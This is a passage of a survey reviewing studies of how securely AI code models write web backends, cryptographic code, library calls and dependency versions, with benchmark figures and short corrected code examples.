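| BaxBench | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench, all 40 backends | 83% | 36% |
| AutoBaxBench, ten hardest backends | 83% | 25% |

The second column divided by the first gives the share of working programs that withstood the attacks. Attacks succeeded against about a quarter of the model's working programs on BaxBench and more than half on AutoBaxBench. A team that checked only whether the code worked would have accepted these vulnerable programs too.

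Part of the difference between the benchmarks comes from the attacks they use. Von Arx and colleagues ran the original BaxBench attacks and their own new ones against the same programs for the original BaxBench backends, and the new attacks marked more than twice as many as insecure. In three backends that handle files, the original attacks only tested for access to forbidden files, while the new ones also tested whether commands could be passed to the operating system. The new attacks missed 164 programs that the original ones caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored as plain text.

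They also left out the class of weaknesses that let an attacker exhaust a server's memory or processing time. Their attacks of this type were often spurious, because the description of the backend did not say how much data it should accept. This is similar to the problem of n. Pearce and colleagues point out that the shopping list program could fall into the same class, since the user can make it allocate any amount of memory.

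*SecRepoBench* (2025), by Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, has coding agents fill in missing code in real repositories, then tests the result for both function and security. The researchers describe it as the most challenging benchmark of its kind at the time.

The main evidence for the models of late 2026 is *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested coding agents built on five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 places in well-known C and C++ projects, such as the video software FFmpeg, where a programmer had once left a memory error. They removed the code at each place, described what it should do, and had the agent write it again. Then they built the project and ran it on the input that had crashed the old version.

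Each place came in two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. GPT-5.6 Sol's code built and did not crash in 91% of attempts when the similar code had the check, and in 42% when it did not. All five agents did worse without the check, by 35 percentage points on average.

Sun and colleagues chose places where a human programmer had already failed, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents make memory errors in ordinary C code. The original programmers' success rate at these places was zero by definition. On the other hand, the test uses only one known input, so code that survives it could still have a different flaw. With 20 places and five attempts at each, a single difficult place can change a score by five percentage points.

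### A language model as the measuring instrument

Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write the same three office scripts, which collect prices from a website, send emails from a template and sort files into folders. They then gave the nine scripts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked it to list no more than five common security vulnerabilities. They did not test the scripts with attacks or a conventional analyser.

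Claude Code reported 45 vulnerabilities, exactly five for each of nine scripts. The number therefore reflects the limit in the prompt, so a script with two flaws might have looked the same as one with twenty. Claude Code then merged duplicates into 17 types, nine of which appeared in code from all three models. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk depends on the task and not on the model, citing severity totals that differ by less than 10%. But the limit gave each model 15 findings before merging, which makes similar totals likely regardless of the code.

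Kahn and Hastings say in their summary that every script had exploitable vulnerabilities, though their method did not include trying to exploit any. The list of 17 includes dead code, which never runs and is not a vulnerability in itself. Other entries are plausible, such as a script that uses a folder name from a settings file without checking where it leads. Kahn and Hastings acknowledge that Claude Code does not replace an expert, and they chose it because an office worker would probably review a script this way. The study is a reasonable picture of that situation, but its measurements have an unknown error rate because nobody established how many flaws Claude Code missed or made up.

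### Have newer models improved?

Vulnerability rates from different years are not directly comparable, because the studies used different tasks and standards. In 2021, 58% of Copilot's completions in the SQL injection scenarios were vulnerable, and in 2026 the models Veracode tested failed 17% of the SQL injection tasks. For cross-site scripting, 19% of Copilot's completions were vulnerable (12 of 63), and the models Veracode tested failed 85% of the tasks. Models are unlikely to have become four times worse at one kind of injection while improving so much at another. Basic and Giaretta avoid such comparisons for the same reason. They also leave out studies centred on agents, so their review mostly describes bare models that cannot run or test what they write.

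The table sets out what each figure counts.

| Source | Code under test | What counted as a flaw | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot's completions of programs that invite a flaw | CodeQL or a human reader finds the expected weakness | About 40% |
| Ghanem, on Tihanyi and colleagues | C programs by nine models | Formal analysis finds a vulnerability | At least 62% |
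| Veracode | Answers to 80 security tasks | A failure in the company's own test | 44% on average |
| Blain and Noiseux | Answers to 500 prompts in five categories | A solver finds a harmful value, or a pattern matches | 55.8% |
| von Arx and colleagues | Working web backends by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | An attack succeeds | About a quarter on BaxBench, over half on AutoBaxBench |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol's code at 20 sites of old memory errors | The known input crashes the program, or the project does not build | 9% or 58%, depending on similar code nearby |

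Only Veracode has repeated the same test over several rounds, and its average score has barely changed. The Next Web notes that the best score fell from 72% to 68% in a year. With 80 tasks, that is a difference of about three tasks, which could easily be due to chance if each model answered each task once. The average covers whichever models were new in each round, both strong and weak, so it reflects the typical model on the market more than the best ones. Even so, a large general improvement should have raised it.

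Within a single study, newer models do not always do better than older ones. In *Broken by Default*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave flawed answers less often than the older GPT-4o (54.0% against 62.4%), but Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave them slightly more often than Llama 3.3 (60.6% against 58.4%). On AutoBaxBench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved to 36% from the roughly 28% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two versions earlier. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than that model.

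Sun and colleagues write that newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities but still a non-negligible number, citing AutoBaxBuilder and SecRepoBench. This is probably right for the leading models on web backends. In early 2025 such models rarely wrote a backend that was both correct and secure, but by the end of the year the best one did so on 60% of BaxBench tasks. The lower score on AutoBaxBench leaves some doubt about how much of that gain carries over to new tasks. BaxBench had been public for months by then, so its task descriptions could have entered training corpora, although model solutions were never released. Stricter attacks could equally account for the drop, and von Arx and colleagues' figures do not separate the two explanations.

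The best models have become better at writing backends that withstand a fixed set of attacks, while the typical model in Veracode's tests writes flawed code about as often as it did a year earlier. Models are much better at writing working code than secure code. Veracode reports that nearly all generated code now has correct syntax. On AutoBaxBench's hardest backends, the leading model got the functions right in 83% of its attempts, but most of those working programs were open to attack.

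## Do code models still suggest outdated cryptography?

Recent models rarely choose a cipher that attackers can break, but they often use a sound cipher in a way that undoes its protection. They have improved much more clearly on mistakes in a single name or number, such as DES or a 512-bit key, than on mistakes in how parts of a program fit together, such as using the same random value twice.

### How cryptographic advice ages

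The US government made DES, a cipher with a 56-bit key, a federal standard in 1977. There are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and almost no one at the time could try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. The US standards agency withdrew DES in 2005, but a Java example that specifies `"DES"` still compiles and runs, and a forum page that recommends it may have no note that the advice has changed.

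In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) collected 3,426 Stack Overflow posts about symmetric encryption (where one key both encrypts and decrypts) in Java. They found DES or another cipher they class as weak in 629 posts. Their weak ciphers include Blowfish, which is dated but not broken.

A password-hashing setting can become outdated even if nobody finds a flaw in the function. For PBKDF2, the recommended number of rounds has risen from 1,000 to at least 600,000. Suppose a thief with a stolen database can compute 10 billion rounds per second. Trying 100 million common passwords against one user's hash would take 10 seconds at 1,000 rounds per guess and an hour and 40 minutes at 600,000. The old code doesn't look wrong, and its 1,000 rounds once came from the official specification.

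### Equal blocks in, equal blocks out

AES, the cipher that replaced DES, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. A longer text needs a mode, a rule for handling multiple blocks. Electronic codebook (ECB) mode encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of text produce identical blocks of output.

Suppose a club encrypts its members' ballots in ECB mode, each ballot filling one block. The outputs here are invented and shortened:

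| Voter | Ballot | Encrypted ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | YES | 9C41 |
| Ben | NO | 27E8 |
| Carla | YES | 9C41 |
| Dev | YES | 9C41 |

Anyone who sees the encrypted column knows that three people voted the same way and Ben voted differently. Ana also knows her own vote, so she can work out everyone else's without the key.

Cipher block chaining (CBC) hides such repeats by mixing each block with the previous block's output before encrypting it. The first block has no predecessor, so the program mixes it with an initialization vector (IV), a value that should be random for every message. If the program always uses the same IV, equal messages again give equal output, and Ana can use the same trick on ballots encrypted as separate messages.

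CBC alone doesn't reveal whether someone altered a message in transit. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) adds a tag that lets the receiver detect changes. GCM needs a nonce, a number that the program must never use twice with the same key.

### Java's shortest line is the insecure one

In Java, the shortest request for AES gets ECB by default:

```java
// flawed: no mode named, so Java uses ECB
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
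c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);

// corrected: GCM with a fresh nonce, stored beside the output
byte[] nonce = new byte[12];
new SecureRandom().nextBytes(nonce);
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key, new GCMParameterSpec(128, nonce));
```

The flawed version is shorter, needs fewer classes and still decrypts to the right text. The word "ECB" doesn't appear in it, so a reader who has learned to avoid that word won't spot the flaw. Firouzi and Ghafari examined 2,797 Stack Overflow posts with AES code and found that 39% used ECB, either by name or by default, and 48% used CBC. ECB's share has fallen in recent years while GCM's has grown.

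### GPT-4 and the Java security libraries

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, wrote 48 programming tasks, three for each of 16 security functions, and left out any hint about secure coding. In September 2023 they asked GPT-4 for 30 programs per task. Of the 1,440 responses, 1,057 gave a valid program, and 946 of those used the library that the task was about. The researchers checked the cryptographic code with CryptoGuard, a static analyser for Java, and then by hand. They found a misuse in about 70% of the programs. Some of the counts for individual tasks are:

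| Task | Misuse | Programs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt with one key | ECB mode | 86 of 89 |
| Encrypt in CBC mode | Predictable IV | 71 of 86 |
| Derive a key from a password | Predictable salt | 57 of 69 |
| Sign a message | Key too short | 45 of 83 |
| Open an encrypted connection | No check of the server's name | 76 of 76 |
| Generate random numbers | Predictable seed | 3 of 87 |

GPT-4 rarely chose an algorithm that was itself broken. Fewer than a fifth of its hashing programs used MD5 or SHA-1, and DES does not appear among the 20 types of misuse that Mousavi and colleagues found. Some of its answers used MD5 in the code but recommended the stronger SHA-256 in the accompanying text.

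The test partly explains some of these misuses. All 59 programs for storing a key had the password written into the code, but a demonstration needs a password, and a careful programmer would replace it. The test doesn't explain the use of a fixed salt or ECB, because the program could have generated a random salt or used a better mode without knowing anything more about the user.

Mousavi and colleagues classified an iteration count as too low only if it was below 1,000, and they found three such cases in 69 programs. The recommended minimum is now 600,000, so they probably missed some cases.

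They also note that GPT-4's 62% misuse rate with Java's cryptography library is close to the 64% that an earlier study found in open-source projects. They suggest that the two rates may be linked, but the tasks differed, so the similar averages could be a coincidence.

### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

Firouzi and Ghafari gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 100 Stack Overflow questions about Java encryption, each with at least one security violation. With the questions as posted, 67 answers were about as useful as the accepted answer, but only three were free of violations. ChatGPT carried over almost every insecure choice in the question's own code.

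When the researchers asked for a secure solution, 42 answers were free of violations, and ChatGPT objected to DES and ECB almost every time. Asking about the line that contained a violation removed the violations from another 26. Of the 32 that remained, 30 used CBC, which ChatGPT did not criticise. Firouzi and Ghafari consider CBC safe outside exchanges between a client and a server, but they count every use as a risk because a snippet does not show where a program will run. Some of those 30 answers may therefore have been acceptable.

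One ChatGPT answer used a modern cipher but was still weak. The prompt asked for a secure algorithm, mode and IV, and ruled out hard-coded secrets. ChatGPT chose AES in GCM mode with a random IV, but it hard-coded the password `Password1` and the fixed salt `deliciously salty`. It made the key by joining the salt, username and password and hashing the result once with SHA-256. A single fast hash does little to slow an attacker who guesses passwords. Because nothing separates the joined parts, the user "user1" with the password "password" also gets the same key as "user" with "1password". When asked about the salt line alone, ChatGPT explained the problem correctly and fixed it.

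The experiment shows that in 2023 a developer had to ask ChatGPT for secure code, sometimes one line at a time. It doesn't show that ChatGPT was safer than the forum, because every question came from a post that already contained a flaw.

### GPT-5.5 on the same Java tasks

In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 on 36 of the GPT-4 study's tasks, covering cryptography and encrypted connections. Each model wrote 30 programs per task. Of GPT-5.5's 1,019 valid programs, 36.6% contained a misuse, compared with 58.5% of Llama's. The GPT-4 study's counts for the same tasks give a misuse rate of 66%.

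The misuse rate has therefore nearly halved since 2023, though Lu and colleagues changed the wording around the tasks and one person did all the manual review. GPT-5.5 had no detected misuse in asymmetric encryption (which uses separate keys to encrypt and decrypt), digital signatures or random numbers. In GPT-4's signature and asymmetric encryption programs, the misuse Mousavi and colleagues counted was keys that were too short, a problem that seems to have gone. Even Llama 3.3 had no detected misuse in those two tasks.

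GPT-5.5 still often failed at deriving keys from passwords, storing keys and opening encrypted connections. Lu and colleagues argue that such tasks require several security decisions that the request leaves out. For example, someone may ask for code that connects to a server without specifying that it must check the server's name. Lu and colleagues also asked for one complete class with a function to test it, which may have led the model to write a password into the code.

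Adding a general instruction to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms cut GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points, but Llama's by only 5.2. Searching documentation, examples and warnings for material relevant to each task helped more. The best automatic search brought GPT-5.5's misuse rate down to 5.6%. When the search covered only a list of known misuse patterns, no valid program had a detected misuse. But the list came from the same 2024 study as the grading criteria, so the model could see what it would be graded on.

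Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off and gave it one attempt per program. A coding agent that compiles and revises its work might do better, but they did not test one.

### Seven models on Python

The rates are much higher in *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cryptographic Python code. *CIPHER* tested seven models on 150 tasks, each with an insecure, a neutral and a secure version of the prompt. An insecure prompt might tell the model to switch off certificate checks "for compatibility". The share of programs with at least one flaw ranged from 56.0% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, to 89.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was 70.0% for GPT-5.1.

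Across all models, asking for secure code lowered the share of flawed programs only slightly, from 74.2% with the neutral prompt to 71.7%. Manolov and colleagues report that models often avoided the mistake the prompt named but made others. The most common problems concerned authentication, such as encrypting a message with no way to detect changes, followed by errors with initialization vectors and keys.

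GPT-4o judged all of this code against a list of 58 types of flaw. The researchers checked 210 of its verdicts against expert judgments, and about 86% were right. A small model might have done best because it wrote shorter programs, which gave GPT-4o less to flag, but Manolov and colleagues do not report program length. The list is strict enough to include keeping a password in memory for longer than necessary, which is hard to avoid in Python. The 56–89% range therefore measures distance from ideal code, and most of these programs may not be open to a practical attack. Lu and colleagues checked for only 13 types of misuse, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies.

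Models may distinguish secure code from insecure code more reliably than they write it. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) compared a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on 48,000 pairs of programs. The programs in each pair serve the same purpose, but one misuses cryptography and the other fixes the misuse. Many of the fixes changed the activations in a similar direction. Adding that direction to the activations during generation raised the share of secure programs by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points across five models, without retraining them.

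### Rust and the functions that weren't there

In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder on Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many mistakes that other languages allow. They asked for programs using one of two modern ciphers, AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, and generated ten programs for each combination of model, cipher and four prompt styles. Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled.

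A plain request worked best, with 21 of 60 programs compiling. When the prompt made the model answer questions about nonces and keys before writing any code, only 4 of 60 compiled. Elsayed and colleagues explain that the models described the right principle but then tried to implement it with a function that did not exist.

The researchers attribute 41.3% of failures to invented functions. That share may be too high, because their examples include `generate_nonce()`, which one of their prompts told the models to use and which appears in a program that compiled. Some models may have called a real function incorrectly or without importing what it needs. The ten attempts were probably very similar, since the researchers set the models to always choose the most likely token, so the 240 programs provide less evidence than 240 independent ones would.

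Of the 56 programs that compiled, 32 could crash if an attacker sent damaged data, because they did not handle a failed decryption. These 32 account for the study's headline figure of 57% vulnerable. Only two programs, both from Gemini, had a critical cryptographic flaw. One had the key "an example very very secret key" written into its code. The other used the same nonce for two encryptions.

Both ciphers combine the key and nonce into a stream of bits, K, and mix it with the text by XOR (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If a program encrypts two texts, P₁ and P₂, with the same key and nonce, the outputs are C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K. XORing the outputs cancels K, leaving C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, so an attacker who knows one text can work out the other. The Gemini program encrypted the same text both times, so an attacker would learn little from the XOR, but reusing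 the nonce can also let an attacker forge messages. The compiler cannot catch the error because each call is correct on its own.

Elsayed and colleagues' abstract lists nonce reuse among the systematic failures of all three models, but they found only one case in 56 programs, which does not support that claim. They did not examine the security of the 184 programs that failed to compile. Every prompt named a modern cipher, so the study cannot show whether these models would have chosen an old one.

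### Old cryptography in new projects

Outdated cryptography also keeps entering public code through new projects. MCP servers are programs that offer outside tools to language models through the Model Context Protocol, a standard published in late 2024. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, examined 9,403 of these servers with their own analyser. They found cryptographic code in 720 and confirmed by hand that 142 of those (19.7%) misused it. Encryption that could not detect tampering was the most common problem, and MD5, SHA-1 and fixed random seeds were also frequent.

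Yan and colleagues did not record which code came from a model, so the 19.7% is not a rate for generated code. Some of the MD5 use may also be unavoidable. They count one server as a misuse that their analyser missed, but it contains what looks like HTTP Digest authentication, an old login scheme that traditionally uses MD5. A program that logs in this way has to compute the hash the other side expects.

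Another server offers DES in ECB mode as a tool. A model that would never write DES code itself could call this tool when a user asks it to encrypt something.

### Which errors have become rare?

As far as these studies can show, models now rarely choose DES. It was already absent from GPT-4's misuses in 2023, and models passed 87% of the tasks on weak algorithms in Veracode's 2026 tests. Keys that are too short seem to have disappeared from the Java tasks. MD5 is less common than it was in old tutorials, but how rare it has become is unclear because Lu and colleagues do not single out hashing in GPT-5.5's results.

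There is less evidence about ECB. All of Llama 3.3's valid programs for ordinary symmetric encryption contained a cryptographic misuse, but Lu and colleagues do not report how many used ECB and how many had a hard-coded key.

Fixed salts, missing authentication and unchecked server names are harder to get rid of than outdated algorithms such as DES. GPT-5.5 still does poorly at deriving keys from passwords and opening connections, the tasks in which GPT-4 used predictable salts and didn't check the server's name. None of these studies measured nonce reuse well enough to show how common it is. Avoiding it is harder than avoiding DES, because the model has to keep track of every place in the program that encrypts something, not just name a different algorithm.

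These studies may be least likely to catch outdated advice about iteration counts. Lu and colleagues took their criteria from the 2024 study, so a program with 1,000 iterations would presumably have passed their test too.

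## Do code models call deprecated functions?

Code models from 2024 and earlier often called deprecated functions, mainly when continuing old code. The leading models of 2026 seldom call a function that exists only in a different version of the library, but they sometimes invent functions, mix up arguments from different versions and pick outdated packages. There is much less evidence on how often they call functions that still work but that their maintainers advise against using.

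### Continuing 28,125 unfinished functions

Wang and colleagues describe their 2024 study as the first to measure the problem. They used the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries, including PyTorch, NumPy and pandas, to pair each deprecated function with its replacement. Then they searched public repositories for code that called either function, and kept the 145 pairs for which they found calls to both. This gave them 9,022 pieces of code that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement.

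Seven models then continued each piece from just before the call. Most of the time, they called neither function of the pair. Some of these lines were wrong, while others reached the same goal in another way, and Wang and colleagues did not try to tell them apart. They used two measures instead. If N is the number of prompts, D the number of completions that call the deprecated function and R the number that call its replacement, then:

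- API Usage Plausibility = (D + R) / N
- Deprecated Usage Rate = D / (D + R)

If a model completes 1,000 prompts and calls either the deprecated function or its replacement in 132 of them, its API Usage Plausibility is 132/1,000, or 13.2%. If 49 of those 132 completions call the deprecated function, its Deprecated Usage Rate is 49/132, or about 37%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 13.2% and 37.4% on these measures.

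Later papers sometimes misstate the second figure. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) both give 37.4% as the share of GPT-3.5's API calls that were deprecated. The 37.4% is the share among completions that called either the deprecated function or its replacement. About 5% of all GPT-3.5's completions called the deprecated function.

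The rate depended heavily on the code before the call:

| Model | Deprecated Usage Rate after outdated code | After up-to-date code | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen, 6 billion parameters | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

Across all seven models, the rate of deprecated calls was 70–90% after outdated code and 9–18% after up-to-date code. The models usually wrote whichever function the original programmer had used. They may have followed the surrounding code, but they may also have seen some of this code in training, since it came from public repositories.

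The overall rate of 25–38% therefore depends partly on the test set, in which about a third of the prompts came from outdated code. GPT-3.5's overall rate would have been about 49% if half the prompts had come from outdated code, and about 24% if a tenth had. A programmer should expect quite different results from the same model when maintaining an old project than when starting a new one.

Wang and colleagues also report that larger models had higher rates of deprecated calls, and the CodeGen results seem to support this. But the larger CodeGen was much better at predicting which function belonged in outdated code, so a larger share of its countable completions came from outdated code. With the same mix, the smaller model's overall rate would rise from 24.9% to about 29%, closing nearly half of the gap between the two.

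### When only the name changes

The Deprecated Usage Rate was below about 25% for NumPy, scikit-learn and TensorFlow, 30–50% for SciPy and 50–70% for PyTorch. Between models, it varied from 30% to 80% for pandas and from 40% to 100% for Transformers, a library of language models and related tools, so little can be concluded about these two libraries. The test set had only 138 prompts for pandas and 163 for Transformers.

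Wang and colleagues explain PyTorch's high rate by the way it changed. In version 1.9, PyTorch moved many linear algebra functions from `torch` to `torch.linalg`, often leaving their use much as before. `torch.norm`, which computes the length of a vector, became `torch.linalg.norm`:

```python
# flawed: deprecated
d = torch.norm(position - goal)

# corrected
d = torch.linalg.norm(position - goal)
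```

The code before a deprecated call can be identical to the code before its replacement, so the model can't use it to tell which name to write. If the replacement needs different preparation, the preceding lines often do indicate which call comes next. Wang and colleagues give `torch.lstsq` as an example of an unchanged function, but it is a poor example because its replacement takes its arguments in the opposite order.

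To test the explanation, they collected the names of variables and functions in the code around each call, and divided the number found in both outdated and up-to-date code by the number found in either. This overlap was 0.056 for NumPy, 0.126 for PyTorch and 0.672 for Transformers, so the libraries with more overlap tended to have higher rates. The fit is loose, since Seaborn, a plotting library, had the least overlap (0.054) but rates ranging from 20% to 60%.

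The mix of prompts probably contributes to the differences between libraries too. About 42% of the PyTorch prompts came from outdated code, compared with 16% for NumPy. But the mix can't be the whole reason, because scikit-learn had 45% and its rate of deprecated calls stayed below 20%.

### How likely is the old name?

A model might write a deprecated call only because random sampling picked an unlikely token. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by always taking the most likely token, then examined the token probabilities in the six models that made them available.

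For each prompt, the researchers fed the model the deprecated function's name token by token and added up the logarithms of the probabilities the model had given each token. They did the same with the replacement's name. Each sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the whole name. As an invented example, suppose that after `torch.` a model gives `lstsq` a probability of 0.5 and `linalg` 0.3, and that after `linalg.` it gives `lstsq` 0.9. The deprecated `torch.lstsq` then has a probability of 0.5 and its replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq`, has 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the model is more likely to write the deprecated name.

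In all six models, the deprecated name was on average more likely after outdated code, and the replacement was more likely after up-to-date code. The p-values for both differences were close to zero, though with thousands of prompts even a small difference can produce p-values that low.

So the models' preference for old names changed with the context, and when a model wrote a deprecated call, its own probabilities usually favoured that call at that point. The test doesn't show where those probabilities came from. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the training data of models such as GPT-3.5, so they used the number of deprecated calls they found on GitHub as a stand-in.

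### Deprecations near the training cutoff

Some deprecated calls are unavoidable, because a model's training data cannot include a deprecation announced after the training cutoff. If the maintainers also added the replacement after the cutoff, its name is not in the training data.

A model can keep calling a deprecated function even if the deprecation was announced before its training cutoff. Suppose public code contains 10,000 calls to the function when its maintainers announce a replacement. If programmers have written 500 calls to the new function by the cutoff, and nothing else in the context favors either function, a model that matches the frequencies in its corpus gives the new name a probability of 500/10,500, or about 5%. With 5,000 new calls, the probability is still only a third, because the old code remains online. The deprecation notice may appear on just a few pages, so it has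 little weight in training compared with thousands of examples.

Liu and colleagues tested whether three small open models, with training cutoffs from February 2023 to February 2024, generate deprecated calls. They took 65,596 pieces of public code that called the up-to-date function from one of Wang and colleagues' pairs, cut each off before the call, and sampled five completions from each model. The deprecated function appeared in at least one completion for about 6–9% of prompts, depending on the model. This rate is low partly because every prompt came from up-to-date code.

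Researchers then tried to make the models unlearn the deprecated functions through further training that lowers the probability of an unwanted output. Functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff were considerably harder to remove than those deprecated before it. One plausible reason is that when the training data predates a deprecation, nearly every example in it uses the old function rather than an alternative.

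The method that worked best, Gradient Difference, trains the model to avoid its deprecated completions while keeping other completions it already produced for the same code. Liu and colleagues prefer this to teaching a fixed replacement because there is often more than one reasonable next line. In one example, a model had to check whether an object was close to its goal. Of its five completions, one used `torch.norm`, one used `torch.linalg.norm` and three compared the positions in other ways. Some of the more aggressive methods removed the deprecated calls but also made the models worse at unrelated code.

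### Forcing the new name

Wang and colleagues tried two fixes that leave the model unchanged. Both use a list of deprecated functions and their replacements, and apply when a completion contains a deprecated function on the list.

The first, REPLACEAPI, edits the model's output. It deletes the deprecated name and everything after it, inserts the replacement, and lets the model continue from there, so the model chooses new arguments. Depending on the model, 85–99.6% of the completions then called the replacement.

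The rest mostly failed because the model added to the end of the function name. In one case, REPLACEAPI changed `tf.saved_model.loader.load` to `tf.saved_model.load`, and CodeGen then added `_meta_graph_def`, making the call wrong. Even when the name was right, only 31–48% of the repaired lines matched what the programmer had written, ignoring the names of the variables that stored the result. Some of the others may have been equally good, but Wang and colleagues found many wrong arguments among them.

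The second fix, INSERTPROMPT, adds a comment with an instruction to use the replacement, then has the model write the line again. The share of completions that switched to the replacement ranged from 25.7% for the smallest CodeGen to 97.2% for GPT-3.5. This fix worked less well than the first because the model could ignore the comment, and several of the models had not been trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek-Coder, a small model that had been, switched in 93.5% of cases. Although GPT-3.5 switched most often, only 20.5% of its lines matched the original.

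Wang and colleagues tested both fixes only on up-to-date code, because they needed a correct line to compare with. The fixes might do worse when the preceding code is outdated, which is when most of the deprecated calls occurred. Someone also has to keep the list current, and the replacement has to exist in the library version the project uses. One piece of code in their test set checks for PyTorch 1.9 or later before it calls `torch.linalg.lstsq`, presumably because earlier versions don't have it.

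### Newer models and changing libraries

Many projects stay on old versions for years, so the newest function is not always the right one. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write code for a particular version. It tracked every public function in 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy and separated those that never changed from those that appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of the functions had changed.

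They gave 13 models three kinds of task: fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, and recall a function's parameters in a given version. The models had no tools and no time to reason. The scores below are averages over these tasks, for the best two models and the best from each of three other makers:

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
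| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2% | 68.9% |

Every model did worse on the functions that had changed, and the gap grew with newer library versions. Cipollone and colleagues report that nearness to a model's training cutoff does not explain this. The cause may be a shortage of examples, since a recent function has fewer calls in public code even if it came out well before the cutoff. When they let three of the models reason before answering the PyTorch tasks, scores rose but the gap still grew at the same rate.

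Models have improved at naming changed PyTorch functions from their descriptions, from 60.0% correct for GPT-4.1 to 84.3% for GPT-5.5. But recalling exact parameters is still a weak point. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% on changed SciPy functions, compared with 99.0% on unchanged ones.

Stating the library version in a comment did not improve the models' choice of function. Describing the function they were supposed to call raised their accuracy by 10–20 points, and Cipollone and colleagues conclude that documentation helps where a version number doesn't. The comparison somewhat favors documentation, because the description also told the models what the programmer wanted, which would help even with a library that had never changed.

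Models hardly ever called a function that exists only in another version of the library. GPT-5.5 did so in at most about 1% of its answers on changed functions. More often, a model named a function that appears in none of the tracked versions and was probably invented. Such names made up 0.5–6.7% of GPT-5.5's answers, depending on the library and the task, and more than half of the smallest Qwen3.5 model's answers when it had to name PyTorch functions from their descriptions. When GPT-5.5 had to recall a full signature, 4–6% of the parameters it listed came from the wrong version. These errors can be hard to notice when the function exists in both versions.

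However, the 1% figure for functions from another version is weak evidence of how often models call deprecated functions. Cipollone and colleagues treat a function as present in a version if the documentation still lists it and the installed library still has it, and maintainers often keep a deprecated function in both for years. They count a call to such a function as an ordinary wrong choice if the programmer used the replacement, and as correct if the programmer used the deprecated function too.

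### Outdated package versions

A model may also choose which version of a library to install. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these choices in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, using 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the models to give the versions either in a comment beside each import or in a requirements file, which lists the packages to install for a project.

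With comments, seven of the ten models gave a version for more than 70% of the libraries. Their choices were very similar. For example, three quarters of the versions given for Requests, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0, although Requests has had more than 50 releases. Depending on the model, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the training cutoff, as one would expect if models repeat the versions they saw most often. Both ends of that range are uncertain because they come from models with no published cutoff, so the researchers asked those models for their cutoff dates.

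Old library versions often have known vulnerabilities. In one example, a model wrote working code that specified version 41.0.3 of `cryptography`, a widely used encryption library. That version installs normally but has seven CVEs. Depending on the model, 36.7–55.7% of the tasks involved at least one library version with a known CVE. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff, so they could have been in its training data.

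Some of that exposure came from the researchers' method rather than the models. When a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026. The vulnerable version they counted most often was Django 6.0.1, which appeared 400 times across all ten models. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the stated cutoffs of nine of those models, so most of the 400 must come from the researchers' default.

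GPT-5.4's results suggest how large this effect is. In requirements files, it specified a version for only about 6% of libraries, so the default determined nearly all versions, and 28.1% of tasks counted as vulnerable. With comments, it specified versions for 95%, and the share of vulnerable tasks rose to 46.2%. The difference of about 18 percentage points is a better estimate of what the model's choices added, though the generated programs differed between the two cases. A CVE in a library also doesn't mean that an attacker can reach the flaw through the program that uses it.

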